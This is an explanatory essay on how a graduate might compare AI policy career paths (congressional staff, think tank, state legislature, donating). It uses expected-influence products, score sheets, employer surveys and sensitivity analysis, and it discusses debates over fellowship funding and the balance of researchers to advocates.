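In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Fellowship. Critics told Politico that the arrangement shifted Washington's attention from present harms, such as discrimination, to speculative catastrophes. They also worried that it would encourage licensing rules that favoured leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the funder.

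Direct control by a funder is unlikely because the offices choose the fellows, supervise them and can ignore their advice, but the funder can still affect which candidates they can choose from. Politicians rely on trusted advisers for subjects they have no time to study, as 80,000 Hours points out when it encourages readers to become those advisers. An office may well hear more about catastrophic risks if it has a free specialist who worries mainly about them, even if nobody has told the fellow what to say.

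A better reply is to ask who would advise the office otherwise. AI companies employ lobbyists and the industry funds super PACs, so an office without a fellow won't necessarily get neutral advice. This argument is most convincing for offices with no other technical staff, and less convincing if the fellow takes a place that a specialist in discrimination or labour law would have filled.

Supporters of the fellowships can't claim both that fellows greatly change AI policy and that it makes no difference who selects them. They could argue that fellows mostly improve the technical quality of bills and leave the priorities to politicians. Researchers could test this by comparing the AI bills and hearing questions of offices that hosted a fellow with those of offices that wanted one but weren't matched. If the host offices wrote clearer bills on the same subjects as the others, that would support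 this argument. If they shifted from discrimination to catastrophic risk, the critics would be right that the money had changed Washington's priorities, and whether readers thought the change was good would depend on which danger they think matters more.

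## Comparing career paths

The graduate has to choose a job long before anyone settles these disputes about V. She can multiply estimates, fill in a score sheet, follow rules of thumb, find out what employers need, or try the work for a few weeks. Each method has a different weakness, so it makes sense to use more than one. Suppose she has also found a third option, a job with a state legislator who is writing AI bills.

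### Common units and score sheets

The five-factor product expresses every path in the same unit, such as percentage points of probability that a federal law passes. She can then rank the paths and see which input put one ahead. Multiplication also treats long shots correctly, because a path with almost no chance of success stays near zero unless success would have an enormous effect. But the product leaves out anything she can't express in that unit, including what a job would teach her and whether the hours would wear her out. She also has to choose a number for C, even if she has little evidence for it.

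A weighted score sheet can include more. She gives each criterion a weight, scores every path out of ten, and adds up the weighted scores. With invented scores, the result might be:

| Criterion | Weight | Congressional office | Think tank | State legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 50% | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Career capital | 30% | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Personal fit | 20% | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Total | | 6.4 | 6.1 | 5.9 |

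If she moves ten points of weight from career capital to fit, the think tank wins by 6.4 to 6.1. Nobody can say which weights are right, so she should at least set them before she scores anything, to avoid adjusting them until her favourite wins.

Adding scores also hides how unlikely a path is to succeed. Suppose one path scores 9 for potential influence and 1 for the chance of achieving it, while another scores 5 on both. Each totals 10, but the products are 9 and 25. She would do better to estimate expected influence by multiplying, enter the result as one line of the sheet, and use the other lines for things like pay and location.

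80,000 Hours lists pros and cons in its career reviews without weighting them. For electoral politics, the pros are low barriers to entry and a wide range of possible impact, and the cons are low pay, a high risk of burnout and the chance of doing harm. Such lists help readers decide what to ask about, but not how much potential impact would justify the risk of burnout.

### Five rules of thumb

For choosing where to work in US AI policy, 80,000 Hours recommends five rules of thumb:

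- Build career capital first. Ask whom you would meet, what you would learn, which skills you would get feedback on, and how strong a credential the job would be.
- Work backwards from the most important issues. Someone worried about catastrophic misuse might choose liability or insurance rules, then look for the institutions that could adopt them. Someone worried about AI systems seizing power might choose mandatory safety tests.
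- Find levers of influence. Ask whether the institution controls money or rules itself, or can reliably influence one that does.
- Prepare for policy windows.
- Consider personal fit. Congress suits people who like fast, sociable work on many subjects, while think tanks suit people who like long research projects. Agencies reward technical expertise and an ability to handle bureaucracy, and advocacy groups reward persuasion.

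These rules match the factors in the product fairly well. Career capital raises A, issues determine V, levers determine C, and windows correspond to W. Fit affects both A and C. None of the rules directly covers what a replacement would do, so someone who follows all five could still choose a job that an equally good candidate would have taken.

The rules can also conflict. By the first, a congressional internship unrelated to AI is the better choice if it provides better contacts. But 80,000 Hours tells people who expect the big decisions within three to five years to concentrate on AI sooner. It doesn't give a formula for weighing the rules against each other, and probably couldn't. The rules work best for ruling out jobs. If a job offers no useful contacts and no route to anyone with power, she can reject it without estimating its impact.

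### What employers say they lack

Employers can see part of R that applicants can't, because they know how many people applied and how good the runner-up was. Researchers can survey employers about which skills they have trouble finding, or about what a hire is worth, for example by asking how large a donation would make up for losing someone they recruited last year.

The donation question gives a funder a dollar figure to compare with the cost of training someone. But employers risk nothing by naming a large sum, and their answers include the disruption of a sudden departure, which they would have avoided by hiring the runner-up in the first place. The figure also measures value to the organisation, which may differ from effect on policy. A think tank might give up $500,000 to keep an analyst whose work has not changed any law.

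80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) reports what 38 leaders of AI safety organisations said about their hiring needs. They found it hardest to recruit chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understand AI. They thought one to three years of general policy experience was plenty for an AI policy role. The published summary doesn't give the dollar value of a hire or the number of leaders who named each shortage, so we can't tell how common each shortage was.

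In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Only a few of the interviews dealt with governance, but in those, interviewees also described a shortage of people with policy knowledge and direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Interviewees thought much of this could be learned only by working in government. The graduate would therefore probably be a stronger candidate for a think tank after two years in Congress than she is now.

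However, a shortage of experienced people doesn't imply a shortage of beginners. MATS found that organisations hired people who needed little supervision because they had too few senior staff to supervise juniors. Forecasts of hiring needs are also uncertain. According to a reply to a reader's question, MATS hadn't formally checked how well its earlier report, from 2024, had held up, but thought it had been broadly right.

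Job advertisements are evidence of what employers tried to hire for. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analysed three years of AI safety and security jobs listed by 80,000 Hours, up to March 2026. About 24 per cent asked for policy skills, and nearly half of those also asked for research skills. Among leadership posts, 34 per cent asked for policy skills and only 9 per cent for research skills. These figures measure demand for skills but not their scarcity, because a job that drew 500 good applicants counts the same as one that stayed empty for a year. They also leave out the many senior posts that organisations fill without advertising.

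Demand for policy skills predates the 2025 survey. Clarke (2023), in *Some talent needs in AI governance*, talked to a small number of people hiring at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies, and all of them wanted staff to develop policy. The agreement between these sources is weaker evidence than it seems, because 80,000 Hours both ran the 2025 survey and chose the jobs that Zurek analysed. None of the sources provides much evidence about congressional committees or state legislatures. Of the 386 public-sector jobs in Zurek's data, 215 were at one British body, the AI Security Institute.

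The graduate can use this evidence to adjust R in the earlier formula, R = 1 − p × (q − f). Suppose the runner-up would achieve 70 per cent as much as she would in the post (q = 0.7), and would otherwise do work worth 20 per cent as much (f = 0.2). If the think tank would certainly fill the post without her (p = 1), R is 0.5. If there is a 30 per cent chance that it would find nobody suitable (p = 0.7), R rises to 0.65.

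### Researchers and advocates

Because of diminishing returns, it also helps to know how many people already do each kind of work. In May 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Washington advocacy group Center for AI Policy, estimated that US AI governance had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate.

He went through organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles and sorted people by job title. He put researchers, fellows and policy analysts in one group, and people in government relations, communications and engagement in the other. He divided managers and support staff between the two. He left out government employees, people working on technical alignment, professors without a link to a policy or advocacy group, and people who recruit or raise funds for the field.

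He also excluded his own group's ten staff, because he expected them to lose their jobs for lack of funding, and the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Neither exclusion changes the ratio much. Counting his ten as advocates would lower it to 3.1, and counting Epoch's 22 as researchers would raise it to 4.0. A person with a research title may also do advocacy, but he calculated that the ratio would still be almost three to one if researchers spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and did it half as well as full-time advocates. He kept the list private, so readers can't easily check how he classified people.

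Green-Lowe thinks the ratio is backwards. He argues that research changes AI companies' behaviour only by making advocates more effective, so it is worth little when few advocates are there to use it. Segerie (2026), in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, cites Green-Lowe's count and proposes one advocate for every researcher, or even three. Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does this kind of advocacy, and warns readers to discount his opinion for that reason.

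Segerie argues that good proposals already exist, but most senior policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. If he is right, the case for research has weakened since 2017, when Brundage preferred it because there were few good proposals to advocate. Segerie also points out that senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with industry and 12 with civil society.

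Another of Segerie's counts depends heavily on definitions. His team searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found one that used the word "takeover". A commenter used an AI model to read the same submissions and found 108, or 7 per cent, that raised loss of control or similar dangers. Segerie agreed that his search had been too narrow, but maintained that fewer than 1 per cent discussed threats to humanity's existence.

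Among critics of a shift to advocacy, Dean Ball worries that acting early will lock in bad rules, and Richard Ngo worries that raising the alarm without concrete proposals will encourage companies to race. Segerie replies that advocates now have clear proposals. Another commenter doubted that current best practices would be enough, which would make further research more valuable, but still thought a decent share of researchers outside the top tier should move into advocacy. Segerie also reports that 40 members of Congress have publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. But if improvements in AI, rather than advocacy, caused most of that rise, one more advocate would add less than the trend suggests.

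The ratio can't settle the dispute by itself. Suppose the field's influence follows a simple formula:

Influence = k × (advocates)^a × (researchers)^b

Here k is a constant, and a and b measure how much advocacy and research matter. One more advocate then adds (a/b) × 3.6 times as much as one more researcher. If advocacy and research matter equally, advocacy is 3.6 times as valuable at the margin. If research matters 3.6 times as much, the present ratio is right. Segerie's proposals in effect assume that a is equal to b or three times as large. The count is useful evidence, but the disagreement is about a and b, which nobody has measured.

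Green-Lowe's count leaves out government employees, so it doesn't help compare the think tank with either legislature. It is more relevant to how the graduate would spend her time at the think tank. Green-Lowe suggests that researchers who spend four weeks on a paper should spend another eight hours getting it to someone with authority to act on it. That seems worth trying even if the right ratio is unknown.

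### Three paths in one unit

The comparison below applies the product to the three paths, using illustrative inputs. The unit is one percentage point of probability that a federal AI law passes.

| Factor | Committee staff | Think tank | State legislative office |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, gets an influential position | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| W, window opens while she holds it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C, change in probability (points) | 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
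| R, left after replacement | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Points on the law concerned | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.28 |
| Reach compared with a federal law | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Left after the risk of preemption | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Points on a federal law | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.028 |

The congressional offer leads to the committee path. A is her chance of getting a committee post, which we put at 20 per cent after adjusting for her record. A doesn't include the chance that she will be there when the committee decides, so we include that in W. If she spends three years in the post and each year has a one-in-five chance of a window, W is 49 per cent, or about half.

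The state job has by far the largest effect on its own law. But we assumed that a law in one state is worth a fifth as much as a federal law, and that federal preemption removes half of that on average. These two adjustments reduce the job's effect from 0.28 points to 0.028. V again cancels out if she would promote equally good policies in each job.

She could also run for a state seat, which would raise C and lower A. 80,000 Hours argues that this path is neglected, and notes that six candidates for California's State Assembly had no primary opponent in 2024. But those were only six of 80 seats, and unopposed candidates are often incumbents whom nobody expects to beat. Even small races can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and take months of unpaid work.

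### How far to trust the ranking

The committee path comes out 20 per cent ahead of the think tank. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the true value of each of the four inputs lies between a third of its estimate and three times its estimate. If the errors are independent and log-normal, their variances add on a logarithmic scale. The product of the four inputs then has twice the spread of a single input, so it is uncertain by a factor of 3², or nine. The 90 per cent range is 0.003 to 0.27 points for the committee path and 0.003 to 0.23 for the think tank.

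A comparison of the two paths involves eight uncertain inputs. The chance that the committee path is really better is:

Φ[ln(0.030 / 0.025) / (√8 × ln 3 / 1.645)] = Φ(0.097) = 54%

As before, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 1.645 converts a 90 per cent range into a standard deviation. The result is barely better than a coin toss. It is still 54 per cent if both jobs depend on the same window, so that W cancels out. A probability of 0.5 can't triple, but applying the threefold uncertainty to the odds of A, W and R instead raises the result only to about 56 per cent. To be 90 per cent confident, she would need the committee estimate to be about 11 times the think tank's.

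Even so, the better path in the same model typically has three or four times as much influence as the worse one, but she can't tell which is better. If she could learn the true inputs before choosing, her expected influence would be about 50 per cent higher than if she took the committee path, or about 30 per cent higher in the version that uses odds. So she has much more reason to look for better information than to refine the arithmetic.

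### Finding the input that would reverse the ranking

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to see when the order changes. Here, small changes are enough:

| Input | Value used | What changes the order |
|---|---|---|
| A, committee | 0.20 | Below 0.17, the committee path comes last |
| R, committee | 0.30 | Below 0.25, the committee path comes last |
| C, think tank | 0.20 points | Above 0.24, the think tank comes first |
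| Loss from preemption, state | 50% | Below 46%, the state path comes first; above 55%, it comes last |

She should start with inputs that could plausibly cross these lines and that she can check quickly. One is A for the committee path. We guessed 15 per cent before adjusting for her record, and that value would put the committee path last, at 0.0225 points. To check it, she can look up where the office's last ten legislative aides went next, which might take an afternoon.

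The loss from preemption could also change a lot. A loss of half implies a preemption risk of about 8 per cent a year for a law that would otherwise last 20 years. At the 20 per cent a year we used earlier, only a quarter of the value remains and the state path falls to 0.014 points. She can follow the preemption bills in Congress, but that won't let her predict the votes. The think tank's C could easily be wrong by more than a fifth too, but she has no quick way to measure it.

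### Asking and trying

80,000 Hours recommends talking to people who have worked in or near a job, because outsiders can rarely judge its career capital from research alone. In the interview with Qureshi, Todd suggests that job seekers ask people at a target organisation how someone with their skills could help, and what to do over the next three months to become the best candidate. Those questions are good for getting hired, but to estimate influence she should also ask what the last three people in the job worked on, which decisions they changed, and who else could have done the same work. Former staff are also worth talking to, because current staff are the ones for whom the job worked out.

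A short trial gives her direct evidence of fit. She could write a policy memo, respond to a public consultation or take an internship. Some employers told MATS Research that they would like four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates as longer programmes do. Others thought that even three months was often too short to identify people who could work independently. She can't learn much about W or V from a trial, because few laws pass in any month.

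A trial is worth doing only if it could change her decision. Suppose the think-tank path is equally likely to be worth 0.045 points, because she is good at the work, or 0.005, because she isn't. The average is 0.025, so without a trial she takes the congressional committee path at 0.030. If a trial correctly shows whether she is good at the work 80 per cent of the time, she joins the think tank after a good result and the committee after a bad one, which raises her expected influence to 0.0335. If the trial is right only 60 per cent of the time, the think-tank path is worth 0.029 even after a good result. That is still less than 0.030, so she would choose the committee either way and the trial has no value.

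Some trials also limit later options. 80,000 Hours warns that working for a politician of one party makes it harder to work for the other later, and that campaign work can affect hiring at some think tanks. A summer on a campaign is therefore a risky way to find out whether she likes politics if she wants to be able to work for either party.

### Keeping options open

When estimates are this close, she can favour the job that leaves her better choices later. Suppose the committee path is equally likely to be worth 0.05 or 0.01 points, and she will know which after two years in Congress. If she can then move to a think tank and still achieve 0.02, starting in Congress is worth 0.035 points (the average of 0.05 and 0.02) instead of 0.030. The 80,000 Hours survey suggests that such a move is realistic, since employers considered one to three years of policy experience enough.

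The think tank may keep other options open. If it is nonpartisan, working there won't tie her to a party, and it could still lead to a White House job, as CSET did for some of its analysts. For each possible move, she should ask how many people have made it recently and whether she would make it herself.

### Donating as a benchmark

She could also take a better-paid job outside policy and give money to people who work on AI laws. In the interview with Qureshi, Todd lists donating first among the ways people can help without changing careers. Suppose she could give $50,000 a year for ten years, or $500,000 in total. To compare that with 0.030 points, she needs to estimate how much donated money it takes to gain one point.

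Kang's study of energy lobbying implies that a group without rivals pays at least $2.5 million per point. At that price, her $500,000 would buy at most 0.2 points, almost seven times the 0.030 expected from the committee path. She could instead fund fellowships, which we estimated earlier might cost $750,000 for each person added to the field. If that person's expected influence is also 0.030 points, a point costs $25 million and her donations buy 0.02 points. Donating matches the committee path when a point costs about $17 million.

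The lobbying price is probably too optimistic for AI, because opponents would spend money too. R also applies to donations, since another donor might have paid for the same work. Some organisations also can't use more money quickly. Todd says METR has about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two a quarter, so a donation would help most if it let METR hire someone it couldn't otherwise afford.

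The benchmark still helps identify weak policy jobs. If a job's expected influence is lower than what she could achieve by donating, she needs another reason to take it, such as career capital. She can also take a policy job and donate, but 80,000 Hours notes that giving to a candidate can associate a person with one party and narrow her later choices.

### Common errors

Several mistakes can produce a confident ranking from weak estimates:

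| Error | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Counting personal fit twice | She raises A for her technical background, then multiplies the result by 1.3 for "fit" | The same fact supports two adjustments |
| Comparing one path's best case with another's average | 0.30 points for a committee aide when a window opens, against 0.025 for the think tank | A and W are missing from one path |
| Mixing units | 0.28 points on a state law against 0.030 on a federal one | The laws differ in reach or durability |
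| False precision | "The committee path is 20 per cent better" | A small change in one input reverses the order |

The score sheet we used earlier could easily count fit twice. If her influence score already reflects how well she would do in each job, a separate fit score should cover only other things, such as whether she would enjoy the work.

Comparing one path's best case with another's average is a mistake that is harder to notice in conversation, because people describe a career through its successes. Someone might compare Dean Ball's months in the White House with an ordinary year at a think tank. In the table's example, this kind of comparison makes the committee path appear to have 12 times the influence of the think-tank path. If the think-tank analyst also has her influential position and an open window, her figure is 0.10 points, and the committee aide has three times her influence.
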